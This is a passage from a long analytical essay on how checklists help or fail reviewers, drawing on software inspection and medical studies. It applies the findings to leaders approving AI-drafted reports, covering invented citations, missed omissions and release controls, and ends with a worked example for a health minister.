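The checklist did not help either group. For the students, the difference between using it and reading without it was not significant. The professionals did significantly worse with the checklist, but this comparison is based on four inspections of each kind. Teams with scenarios found the most faults, although the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered.

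Porter and Votta blame the checklist's general questions, which came with no method for answering them. They wrote the scenarios by replacing some of those questions with procedures, so many of the questions have a close counterpart in the scenarios.

| Question on the checklist | Step in a scenario |
|---|---|
| Are the functional requirements consistent with the overview? | List every data object in the overview and see whether the interface section includes it |
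| Are the requirements clear and unambiguous? | Look for a sequence of events that could produce more than one output |
| Does each change of mode have a single definite result? | For each mode, look for events that would allow a change into two or more others |

A mode is a state of the system, such as the cruise control being on or off. The first question on the checklist names two things to compare, but they are whole sections of a document of 24 or 31 pages. A reviewer could skim both and answer yes. The scenario breaks the comparison into small steps, and a reviewer who follows them will reach each object the interface section left out.

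The other two scenario steps require the reviewer to invent a sequence of events and work out what the system would do, rather than compare things already on the page. This takes skill and judgement, but it has a definite result, because the reviewer either finds a sequence that causes trouble or doesn't. Checking that text is "clear and unambiguous" has no such result, and a sentence often seems clear to someone who has thought of only one meaning.

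However, the scenarios also divided the work. The members of a scenario team had separate jobs, while all three members of a checklist team looked for the same faults, so their findings could overlap. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better instructions and how much from each person having less to look for.

Porter and Votta also measured what happened when the team met to combine its findings. Professionals discovered 5 per cent of the known faults for the first time at the meeting, but failed to report 6.7 per cent that a member had already found alone. The students also lost more faults than they gained. Reviewers may have forgotten a fault, or colleagues may have talked them out of it.

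### Did the result hold up?

Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) independently repeated the experiment with the original team's materials in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*. They found no evidence that scenarios worked better, but they confirmed that meetings did not increase the number of faults found.

Other researchers developed a related method, perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document. A reviewer acting as a tester, for example, writes test cases from it and notes where they can't. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, compared this method with checklists in three studies of 60 professional developers reviewing program code at Bosch Telecom. Pairs who read from a perspective found more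 defects, with less effort per defect, than pairs who used checklists.

Laitenberger and colleagues give four reasons why checklists might do worse. Checklists are usually based on past defects, so reviewers may overlook new kinds. They contain too many questions and give little advice on how to answer them. Reviewers don't have to write down how they reached an answer, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. Every reviewer also has to check the whole document, which can overwhelm them with detail. Like "set" on a flight deck, a "yes" on such a list is uninformative, whereas a reviewer who has to produce a test case leaves evidence of the work.

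Laitenberger and colleagues also report that two experiments with students after the 1995 study found no advantage for scenarios, possibly because the students knew too little about the subject and had too many new things to learn at once. A combined analysis of five experiments still favoured scenarios, but the size of the effect was very uncertain.

Ciolkowski (2009) pooled the results of several experiments in a later meta-analysis, *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, and found less support for the method. Teams using it on requirements documents did better than teams with no guidance but worse than teams with checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias, so the results may have depended partly on who ran the experiment.

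If perspective-based reading beats unguided reading, and checklists beat perspective-based reading, then checklists should also beat unguided reading. That conflicts with the claim that checklists are no better than unguided reading, but the experiments behind the two comparisons may well have differed in an important way, because researchers used "checklist" for lists of different lengths and quality. The software evidence therefore doesn't show that assigned roles are always better than a list. But it shows that giving reviewers a list of general questions can be no better than giving them nothing, even when they are professionals and the document is full of faults.

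### Checklists for chest X-rays

A radiologist who finds one abnormality on an X-ray is more likely to miss another. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search" (AuntMinnie, *A checklist*). A checklist seems a natural remedy because it would make the radiologist keep checking the other parts of the chest.

Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa had unexpectedly found that describing aloud what they were looking at protected radiologists from this error. The researchers thought each radiologist might have made up an informal checklist to keep talking. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006) tested a formal one. Twenty readers examined 57 chest X-rays, about half of which showed a real abnormality. Each reader saw every X-ray twice, once with a simulated lung nodule added and once without.

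With the checklist, the added nodule did not make readers miss more of the other abnormalities. But their accuracy was poor with or without the nodule, at 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers in the earlier study who had described their search aloud. The score is the chance that a reader will rate an abnormal film as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect reading 1. Berbaum and colleagues advised against using the checklist. They suggested that radiologists can follow their own strategy when they describe a search aloud, but may have to follow a different one when they use a list.

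Both studies used the same films, but the readers took part in separate experiments, so other differences might explain part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't show that the checklist was worse than ordinary silent reading. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) later pointed out, in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, that the readers had to turn away from the X-ray to use the list.

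The 2016 experiment used a spoken checklist so that readers did not have to look away. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The nodule made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities, and the checklist did not prevent this. So having to look away was not the only problem in 2006.

A checklist helped medical students find more abnormalities on some chest X-rays. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students in the Detection*, randomly assigned 40 students to read 18 X-rays with or without a checklist. On the 13 films with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1 per cent of them and the others found 41.9 per cent, a difference of about one abnormality for every four films. The groups did not differ significantly on the three films with a single abnormality or the two normal films, but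 five films are too few to rule out a difference.

The students' list was organized by region of the chest, and for most regions it named common traps and diagnoses that doctors often miss, such as a displaced windpipe or a rib fracture. Kok and colleagues expected students to gain more than radiologists because students have not yet developed an automatic search. Seven of the 20 students who used the list thought it was incomplete and might mislead them. For example, a student who reads "rib fractures" may look for fractures and forget to check for other rib problems.

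Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because a list also helped Sibbald's experienced cardiology fellows. They used it to work out the heart rate and time intervals, which they could compare with normal values. A radiologist who reads "Lungs" on a list learns where to look but gets no value to compare.

### What a useful item gives the reader

The mixed results have led some people to conclude that checklists suit only routine work. *Checklists*, an overview by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguishes slips from mistakes. People make slips when their concentration lapses during a task they do almost automatically. They make mistakes when a task needs active thought and they lack the experience or training for it. The agency recommends checklists for preventing slips, which it considers more common. For wrong diagnoses and other errors that come mainly from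 faulty reasoning, it suggests that training, supervision and decision support may be better.

This fits the agency's main example of success, a checklist that greatly reduced infections from the tubes that intensive-care staff place in large veins. Ho and colleagues note that its designers had distilled a 120-page guideline into five steps. Strong evidence supported each step, so during the procedure the staff only had to remember the steps and did not have to decide whether each one was a good idea.

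But the agency's advice is too broad if it means keeping checklists out of diagnosis altogether. Checklists helped both Sibbald's fellows and Kok's students make diagnoses. Diagnosis depends on judgement, but also on smaller steps that even an expert can forget, such as measuring an interval or looking at the ribs.

White's chemotherapy experiment suggests that checklists help more with specific comparisons than with open-ended judgements. The nurses caught most wrong-patient errors when an item named two things to compare, but they caught no clinical errors when a prompt asked whether the order made sense.

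Some checklists for diagnosis consist mainly of judgement items. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes one called TWED, which stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors. It prompts doctors to question their first diagnosis, look for other possibilities and consider what might be influencing them. These prompts are sensible, but a doctor who is confident in the diagnosis can answer them all without looking again at the patient or the test results. A designer could add a more demanding item, for example one that has the doctor write down a finding the diagnosis doesn't explain. This resembles the software scenarios, in which the reviewer had to produce something specific.

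Specific items do not always make a checklist helpful. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a review, includes a study in which doctors who used a checklist of symptoms were no more accurate than doctors giving their usual care. The radiograph experiments also show that items can direct people to the right places without helping them.

The evidence therefore suggests that a checklist is more likely to help a reader if each item names two specific things to compare, or one to find or produce, and if the reader can tell when the result is wrong. None of these researchers tested this directly by giving people the same errors to find with items that meet these conditions and items that don't. White comes closest, but clinical errors may be harder to find than wrong armbands, whatever the item's wording.

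This rule limits what the flight-deck advice can achieve. Stating a value instead of "checked" works for the number of complaints in the bus report, since the reader can copy it from the table. A pause before release or a second reader may give people another chance to notice a bad recommendation, but neither makes the recommendation easier to assess. No wording can make "The city should extend the timetable" as easy to verify as a cockpit setting with an indicator light.

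Comparisons can also miss errors, because two things can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the bus report's table omits complaints that passengers made by telephone. The sentence about the 12 per cent fall will still match the table. Comparing the table with the city's complaint records would reveal the omission if those records include the calls. If they don't, someone has to know that passengers also complain by telephone to notice that those complaints are missing.

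## Which design choices matter when a leader approves an AI draft?

Suppose an AI system wrote a report on the city's buses, and the head of the transport department has half an hour to approve it before it goes to the council. She did not count the complaints or study the routes herself, so she has no results of her own to compare with the report. She has time to read it all or to trace a few figures back to their sources, but not both. Most of the sentences are correct, but the wrong ones are unmarked and just as fluent as the rest.

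A reader would hardly think to look for some errors in AI drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI products that write a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. Two of the three included a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. The auditors confirmed at least one failure in 31 per cent of the 565 notes. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts who reviewed documents that AI had drafted for drug regulators found more ordinary errors: wrong numbers, missing results from control groups, and claims that an effect grew with the dose when it did not. They rated none as critical.

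### How many errors do people catch?

The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where some doctors already use AI to draft replies to patients. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts, four of which contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice about Covid vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

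At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only one doctor caught all four. The doctors caught at most 35 per cent of the errors, so the share of faulty messages fell from 22 per cent before the review to no less than 14 per cent after it. Even so, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

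These doctors had an easier job than the head of transport in one respect, because they were qualified to write the replies themselves. The researchers suggested that the many sound drafts had made them less watchful, which fits what happens to pilots whose checks nearly always find nothing wrong. But four errors are too few to give a general detection rate, no real patient was waiting for a reply, and the simulation did not test a remedy.

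A smaller study had a better result. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors completed discharge notes from AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. With only one invented passage, the study can't show how often doctors would catch others.

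In everyday work, clinicians often don't use the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes three trials in which clinicians used 12 to 20 per cent of the drafts, although in one of them the share later rose to 36 per cent. In a fourth trial, doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) similarly reports that errors and unnecessary detail in drafts can leave doctors with more editing. The head of transport is under more pressure than a doctor to accept a draft she dislikes, because a doctor can write a new reply but she can't write a new bus report in half an hour.

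### Do prompts to think harder help?

Software can make readers stop by asking a question before letting them continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such questions on 214 people recruited online. Each person reviewed five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw a plan listing the AI's proposed steps and a draft based on that plan. In three of the tasks, the researchers had put a flaw in the plan, such as a missing essential step, and the draft had the same flaw.

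Participants first rated how ready the output was. One group then clicked "Proceed". A second group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A third group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A fourth group did both tasks. Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the flaw or, when there was no flaw, did not claim to find one.

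None of the groups that answered questions was significantly more accurate or less likely to accept a flawed draft than the group that clicked "Proceed". People who looked for assumptions did better than people who answered the what-if question, and answering both questions was not significantly better than answering one. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful, so asking users which prompts they prefer may be a poor way to choose them.

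With 45 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Its two analyses of accuracy also contradict each other. In the raw results, the assumptions group was the most accurate of the four. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, it was the least accurate, with an odds ratio of 0.45 compared with the "Proceed" group. The order of the other groups also reversed, and the flawed tasks went from harder to easier. An error that swapped accurate and inaccurate answers in one analysis could explain all of these reversals, in which case the assumptions question may have helped. As they stand, the results don't show whether it helped, did harm or made no difference.

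Like the "does this order make sense?" prompt on the chemotherapy checklist, these questions call for thought without naming two things to compare. Ghosh and colleagues did not test a list of specific comparisons or a forced delay, and they did not require participants to sign anything.

### Two court orders that escaped review

On 30 June 2025, the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix. On 22 July, a defence lawyer wrote to the court about mistakes in the opinion. On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, had issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The defendants asked him to clarify or correct the order, and his chambers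 replaced it on 23 July.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that two court orders misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. These errors were serious because court orders have the force of law.

Both judges explained themselves in October, after Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to them. Neals (2025) said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already prohibited this, but he had given the rule only orally. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft the order from public information about the case.

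In both chambers, staff were supposed to put every draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. Both judges said that an early draft had gone onto the public record before this happened. These cases are therefore more like Northwest Flight 255, whose crew never started the taxi checklist, than like a judge studying an AI draft and missing the errors. Better checklist questions would not have helped, because nobody put the drafts through the review.

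Neither judge explained who had posted the draft or why nothing had stopped it. In each case, lawyers for the other side or the state had a strong reason to read the document closely and complain. An internal report may have no such reader, so its errors could go unnoticed for much longer.

Neals put his ban on AI in writing and said he had strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases is a good check because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, and the judge can compare quotations with the original. But both chambers already required several reviews, and the drafts were released without them. Neither judge described a step that would stop staff from posting an order before the reviews were complete.

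The ban also depends on people obeying it, and the intern had already broken both the judge's rule and the law school's policy. Other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more from using AI than from banning it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

The federal courts had issued interim guidance on 31 July, after both orders. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it as saying that users should independently verify everything AI produces, and that anyone who approves the use of AI is accountable for the work. The guidance makes clear who is responsible, but a judge with a full docket still has to decide what to verify and how.

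### Which choices carry over

The table lists a verdict on each design choice for a leader approving an AI draft. "Tested" means researchers tried the design choice with people reviewing AI output. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from cockpits, hospitals or inspections of human-written documents.

| Design choice | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Use do-confirm only if someone formed a view before reading the draft | Partly tested, on short AI answers |
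| Pause point | Block release until the review is complete, and leave time to send the draft back | Inferred; the judges' cases support it |
| Killer items | Check the claims that would do most harm if wrong and that someone can trace | Inferred |
| Wording | Name two things to compare | Inferred; general prompts tested, with unclear results |
| Length | Keep the list short enough to do every check properly | Untested |
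| Roles | Have a second person check without relying on the first | Inferred |
| Rank | Let a junior reviewer stop the release | Inferred |

#### Forming a view before reading

In several experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. They then showed the doctors an AI system's answers with sources and let them change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. The doctors replaced 110 wrong answers with right ones and 23 right answers with wrong ones.

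Committing to an answer early protected these doctors only partly. In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31. Pathology experts did worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI estimate. They made 560 judgements of whether the figure was above or below 25 per cent, and the AI's advice led them to correct 29 wrong ones and abandon 38 right ones.

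Two studies compared answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, and neither showed that answering first is better. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. The radiologists relied too much on wrong advice, so the gains were small, and both orders took about the same time.

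The best reason for a leader to form a view first is therefore logical. If she doesn't, she is answering questions about a text that may already have persuaded her. The head of transport can't write the whole bus report in advance, but before opening it she could note what else changed that year and whether she would expect complaints to fall. If she doesn't know, somebody who works on the routes could do this for her. None of these experiments involved a long document, where a disagreement is harder to notice than in a single diagnosis.

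#### Stopping the release

The judges' cases suggest that the pause point matters more than any individual item. For the pause to work like the surgical time-out, whoever publishes or files a document must refuse to do so without a record of the review. The person who wrote the draft, or prompted the AI to write it, should not be able to release it alone.

Time pressure may also make mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a right answer for a wrong AI one about 7 per cent of the time, with or without time pressure. Their errors seemed to be larger under pressure, but there were too few of these cases for a statistical test. Even if time pressure has no direct effect on attention, a tight deadline makes it harder to send a draft back, and a leader who has no time to reject a draft has little reason to look for faults.

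#### Choosing and wording the items

The killer items in a document are the kinds of statement that could do serious harm if wrong, such as the main figure behind a recommendation or a quotation attributed to a named person. How often an error occurs also matters, and some errors are more likely in an AI draft than in one by a competent human writer. Few lawyers would invent a quotation, but AI has done so in a court order, which gives a designer good reason to include a check for it.

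In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI systems reviewed AI drafts, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers. The systems caught 32 per cent of the defective drafts when they could look up one line, 48 per cent with three lookups and all of them with nine, which covered every line. If each defective draft had one wrong line, choosing lines at random would have caught 11 per cent with one lookup and 33 per cent with three. Choosing lines well therefore made a large difference, but reviewers with three lookups still missed about half the defective drafts.

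Evidence from chemotherapy and software inspection favours checklist items worded to name two things to compare. Ghosh and colleagues tested general questions, and their results give no good reason to prefer that wording. But with AI drafts, a comparison can also mislead. In Chanda's experiment, doctors judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. When they thought a source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support.

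This is an association, since nobody assigned the supporting sources at random, and wrong answers that appeared well supported may also have been more plausible. It still shows the weakness of an item such as "Does the draft cite its sources?" A leader could truthfully answer yes and become more confident in a false claim. It is better to have her look up the passage in the source, which would have exposed the invented quotations in the court orders. But Chanda's doctors were already looking at the sources when they made their mistakes, so this check can't guarantee a correct judgement.

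#### Length, roles and rank

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often drafts are wrong and how much harm a missed error does. The AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* were told that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. A full check of nine lookups therefore takes 27 minutes. If a proportion *q* of drafts contains an error, and a full check always finds it, the check saves an average of 600*q* minutes per draft, so it is worthwhile when *q* is above 4.5 per cent. If only one draft in 100 were wrong, the same check would be worthwhile only if a missed error wasted more than 45 hours.

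An organisation could use this calculation to give a court order a longer check than an internal memo. It would need to know its error rate, which it can learn only by checking some drafts thoroughly. The calculation also treats the reviewer's attention as constant, but it is unclear, for documents as for cockpits, whether people check each item less carefully when a list gets longer.

Wingate's second clerk provides mutual redundancy only if the review is independent. A clerk who knows that a colleague has approved the draft may assume that the colleague opened the cases. It would be safer for the second clerk to go to the sources before seeing the colleague's answers.

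Rank may matter more in an office than on a flight deck, because a law clerk has less standing to contradict a federal judge than a first officer has to correct a captain. A clerk who can put a document on hold by reporting a mismatch doesn't have to win an argument with the judge first. This is an inference from the cockpit, and nobody has compared review teams that have this power over AI drafts with teams that don't. The junior reviewer also has to know enough to find the mismatch. In the discharge-note study, the doctor who left in the invented splint was the least experienced, although one person's mistake is weak evidence.

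### Can another AI system check the draft first?

If doctors miss most of the errors in short messages, a leader might reasonably want software to read a long report before she does. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best AI system he tested in the first half of 2026 found 71 of the errors, for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst found 30. Stronger models have come out since, so the overall pattern is more useful than the scores.

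Running the same model three times did not find more errors, but combining the results from all the systems brought the total to 93. An organisation would therefore probably gain more from adding a second model than from running the first one again. It may also help to check a draft with a different model from the one that wrote it, because a model may overlook the kinds of error it makes. Litvak did not test this, since the papers in his study had human authors.

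The system that found 71 errors made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct, and some may have identified real faults in the original papers. But a leader who receives 51 comments on every report can't check them all, any more than she can check the whole report. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did measure false alarms. Human researchers examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 papers, about five per paper, and confirmed 263 of them, or 83 per cent. The same checker found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes.

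AI checkers have particular trouble with missing information. All seven errors that none of Litvak's systems found were deletions. Fox and colleagues removed single facts from medical notes and asked AI checkers to compare the notes with transcripts of the consultations. They measured how well each checker distinguished a flawed note from the same note without the flaw, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5. Eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

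Rewording the instructions and having the model vote several times did not stop the AI checkers from missing omissions. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript, such as the patient's allergy, and then checked whether the note recorded each one. The better of two versions detected 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the complete ones. The checkers still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

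Doctors in Biro's simulation caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, roughly the rate at which they caught other errors, according to Fox and colleagues. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but neither result would justify relying on one reviewer, human or AI, to catch omissions.

An AI checker can also become less thorough if its users tell it that drafts are usually sound. In one test in *Counting the Bandages*, 30 per cent of the drafts were wrong. The AI reviewers made about seven fewer lookups per draft when researchers told them the figure was 3 per cent than when they had the correct figure. An organisation may therefore weaken the check without noticing if it describes its drafts as reliable in the checker's instructions.

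These studies measured what AI checkers found, but did not observe a leader using the results to decide whether to approve a document. A list of specific mismatches could direct her attention to the right places. A report of "no problems found" could lead her to stop looking, as pilots can when an alerting system stays silent. As a precaution, she could complete her own checks before opening the AI's report, but this is untested and would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

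### Can any list replace reading the draft?

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a strong argument that reviewing an AI-drafted legal document can't fulfil the lawyer's duty "even in principle". It separates two kinds of error. A reviewer can find an invented citation by looking it up in a legal database. But if the draft leaves out a precedent that the court has to follow, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, and someone has to redo the AI's research to find it. On this view, a completed checklist is worse than useless if it persuades a leader that she can sign a document she has not read.

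She should read the whole bus report if she can, because she may find a contradiction or a weak argument that no checklist item covers. But reading doesn't reliably catch errors either. The doctors in Biro's simulation had only short messages to review, and most of them still missed each error. Someone following an argument may not stop to compare the 12 per cent in the text with the table, and a checklist item that requires the comparison can catch an error that an attentive reader missed.

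Careful reading won't reveal an omission such as a missing precedent either, because finding it takes knowledge from outside the draft. A person with access to the source material can list what the document must contain and then look for each point, as the improved AI checkers did. This means redoing part of the work, and some omissions are still missed. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions.

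A leader can delegate that part of the work to someone who knows the subject, as long as that person does it before relying on the draft. If nobody has done it, the leader can still use a checklist to confirm that the figures match the tables and the quotations are real. The head of transport would then have checked the bus report's figures and quotations, but would be taking its recommendation to extend the timetable on trust.

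## What would such a checklist look like in practice?

Suppose a health minister has until five this afternoon to send a 60-page policy paper to the cabinet office. An AI system wrote it from her department's files. The paper recommends replacing twelve small rural clinics with vans staffed by nurses. It reached her office at noon, and her only free hour is from two to three.

The checklist in this example is a proposal based on evidence from cockpits, hospitals and document reviews. Nobody has trialled it, and the clinics, times and costs are invented.

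### A list that takes one minute

Many offices would write something like this:

1. Accuracy checked
2. Figures checked
3. Sources checked
4. References complete
5. Quotations checked
6. Legal issues considered
7. Costs reviewed
8. Risks considered
9. Options considered
10. Evidence balanced
11. Recommendation justified
12. Stakeholders consulted
13. Equality impact considered
14. Consistent with government policy
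15. Tone appropriate
16. Spelling and formatting checked
17. Confidential material removed
18. AI use appropriate
19. Human review completed
20. Minister content to approve

An aide can tick all twenty items in a minute, at three seconds each, without opening the paper. Reading the paper would take two hours at two minutes a page, but the completed form would look the same either way.

The aide could glance at the tables, see nothing odd, and honestly tick "Figures checked", because the item doesn't specify which figures to check or what to check them against. Item 19 is circular because it requires confirmation that human review has taken place, when the form itself is supposed to be that review.

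### What the staff do first

The better version has two lists. Two aides, neither of whom prompted the AI, work through the first one before the minister opens the paper. It is a read-do list because the aides have no practised routine for this job. One aide reads out each item, the other does it, and the first writes down the answer.

| Item | Required answer | Error it targets | Why it is on the list |
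|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening the paper, ask the official who runs the clinics what the options are | The official's name and each option | A missing option | Nothing in the finished text reveals it |
| Open every source in the reference list and find where the paper cites it | A page number, "not found" or "not cited" | Invented references | AI drafts have contained them, and each takes about two minutes to check |
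| Copy the five figures behind the recommendation from their sources | Value, unit, year and source page | A wrong or misread figure | One such error could reverse the decision |
| Copy the original of each quotation and legal provision the paper relies on | The original words and their location | Invented or altered wording | AI-drafted court orders have contained both |
| List the main findings of the most important source, then look for each in the paper | A page number for each, or "absent" | An inconvenient finding left out | AI checkers found more omissions when they worked this way |

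For the third item, the first aide names each figure, for example "cost per visit, mobile clinic", without giving its value. The second aide writes down the value in the source before hearing the one in the paper, because nurses in White's chemotherapy experiment who had already read one number may have expected the next one to match.

If the paper has 60 references, opening them all takes two hours of staff time. The other items might take two more, so two aides sharing the work could finish by two o'clock. Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, argues in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that if a tool saves ten minutes of drafting and an experienced colleague then spends fifteen minutes checking, the work has only moved, and the organisation should know who is now doing it.

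Checking every reference can prevent a leader from having to withdraw a published document, as happened in South Africa. The Cabinet had approved an 86-page notice containing the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, withdrew the policy 16 days after publication because its reference list included fictitious sources. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without properly verifying them.

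Malatsi said his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first version of the draft (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026). But he acknowledged that they had not examined the reference list (Whitehead, *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*, 2026). A new draft is due by March 2027.

A quick spot check could easily have missed the invented references. Malatsi told Parliament that there were up to six, according to iAfrica, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) says at least 10 per cent of the academic sources were invented. Suppose a list has 60 references and six are false. An aide who checks five at random will miss all six about 58 per cent of the time, and one who checks twenty will still miss them all about 8 per cent of the time.

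In the same month, the news site News24 found apparent AI inventions in 102 of the 148 references in a South African white paper on immigration, as Briefly News reports in *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026). Opening five of those references at random would have missed all the inventions only about once in 400 tries. An office doesn't know in advance how many of its references are invented.

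In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department responsible said it thought someone had generated the white paper's references and attached them afterwards, because the text did not cite them. The aides must therefore also find where the paper cites each source. They can't rely on recognising an author, either. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names.

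### Five questions for the minister

At two o'clock, the minister's private secretary reads her the second list and writes down her answers. The secretary has the aides' results but doesn't suggest answers.

| Question | Required answer | Error it targets | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before you open the paper, what recommendation do you expect, and why? | One or two sentences | Accepting a fluent argument without forming a view | She needs something to compare the paper with |
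| Which version did the staff check, who checked it, and what could they not confirm? | Version number, names and each failed item | An unchecked or outdated draft | Two judges' chambers released drafts that had skipped review |
| Which figure would change the decision if it were wrong? Read it in the paper and in its source | Both values and both page numbers | A wrong figure behind the recommendation | It could do great harm, and she can trace it herself |
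| How does the recommendation in the summary differ from the one in the last chapter? | Both page numbers and any difference in scope, cost or date | A summary that doesn't match the paper | Other ministers may read only the summary |
| Which option came second, and why did it lose? | The option, the reason and a page number | A recommendation with no real comparison behind it | She has to follow the argument to answer |

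For the first question, she might write, "Close the clinics nearest a hospital and keep the rest, because some patients can't travel." If the paper recommends closing all twelve, she knows to check whether it addresses the patients who can't travel.

Guidelines for judges support forming a view independently. In *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, Dixon et al. (2025) warn users against becoming "anchored" to an AI system's answer. They also warn that people accept an AI result more readily when it fits what they already believe. If the draft recommends exactly what the minister expected, she may relax too soon, so she still needs to go through the other questions.

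The second question comes early because the rest of her work is wasted if she has the wrong version. Answering all five questions might take 25 minutes. She can spend the remaining 35 minutes of her hour reading the chapters on the options and the recommendation, though she won't have time for the whole paper.

### Where the paper stops

The pause point is the handover to the cabinet office. The filing officer must refuse the paper unless it comes with both completed lists, each marked with the paper's version number. The official who prompted the AI can't file the paper. The minister finishes at three, which leaves the department two hours to correct a mistake.

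The version number matters because someone can review and correct a draft, then send the wrong version. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected one. In the minister's office, any change after the check, even a correction, creates a new version, and the aides repeat the checklist items it affects.

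Either aide can put the paper on hold by writing "not found", "not cited", "absent" or "does not match". The drafter then has to change the text or produce a source that settles the point. A colleague can't lift the hold by explaining that the figure is probably fine.

If a minor claim fails, the drafter corrects or deletes it and the aides check again. The whole paper goes back if one of the five figures, a quotation or a law fails, or if more than two references are missing. Several invented references suggest that nobody checked the draft properly, so deleting them would remove the evidence and leave the other errors in place. The limit of two is arbitrary, and an office could choose another.

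South Africa's Department of Home Affairs withdrew only the reference list and kept the white paper, which it said still accurately reflected the government's position. That may be true, but the withdrawal left readers with no reference list for checking the paper's factual claims.

If the department can't fix the clinics paper by five, the paper misses the cabinet meeting. The minister has to accept this before the afternoon begins, or her staff will learn that a hold lasts only until the deadline.

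### A fault the list catches, and one it misses

Suppose someone tests the list by planting an error in a practice copy. In a trial of the vans, each visit cost $83, compared with $61 at the clinics. The tester changes $83 to $38 throughout the copy, so it now appears to show that vans are cheaper.

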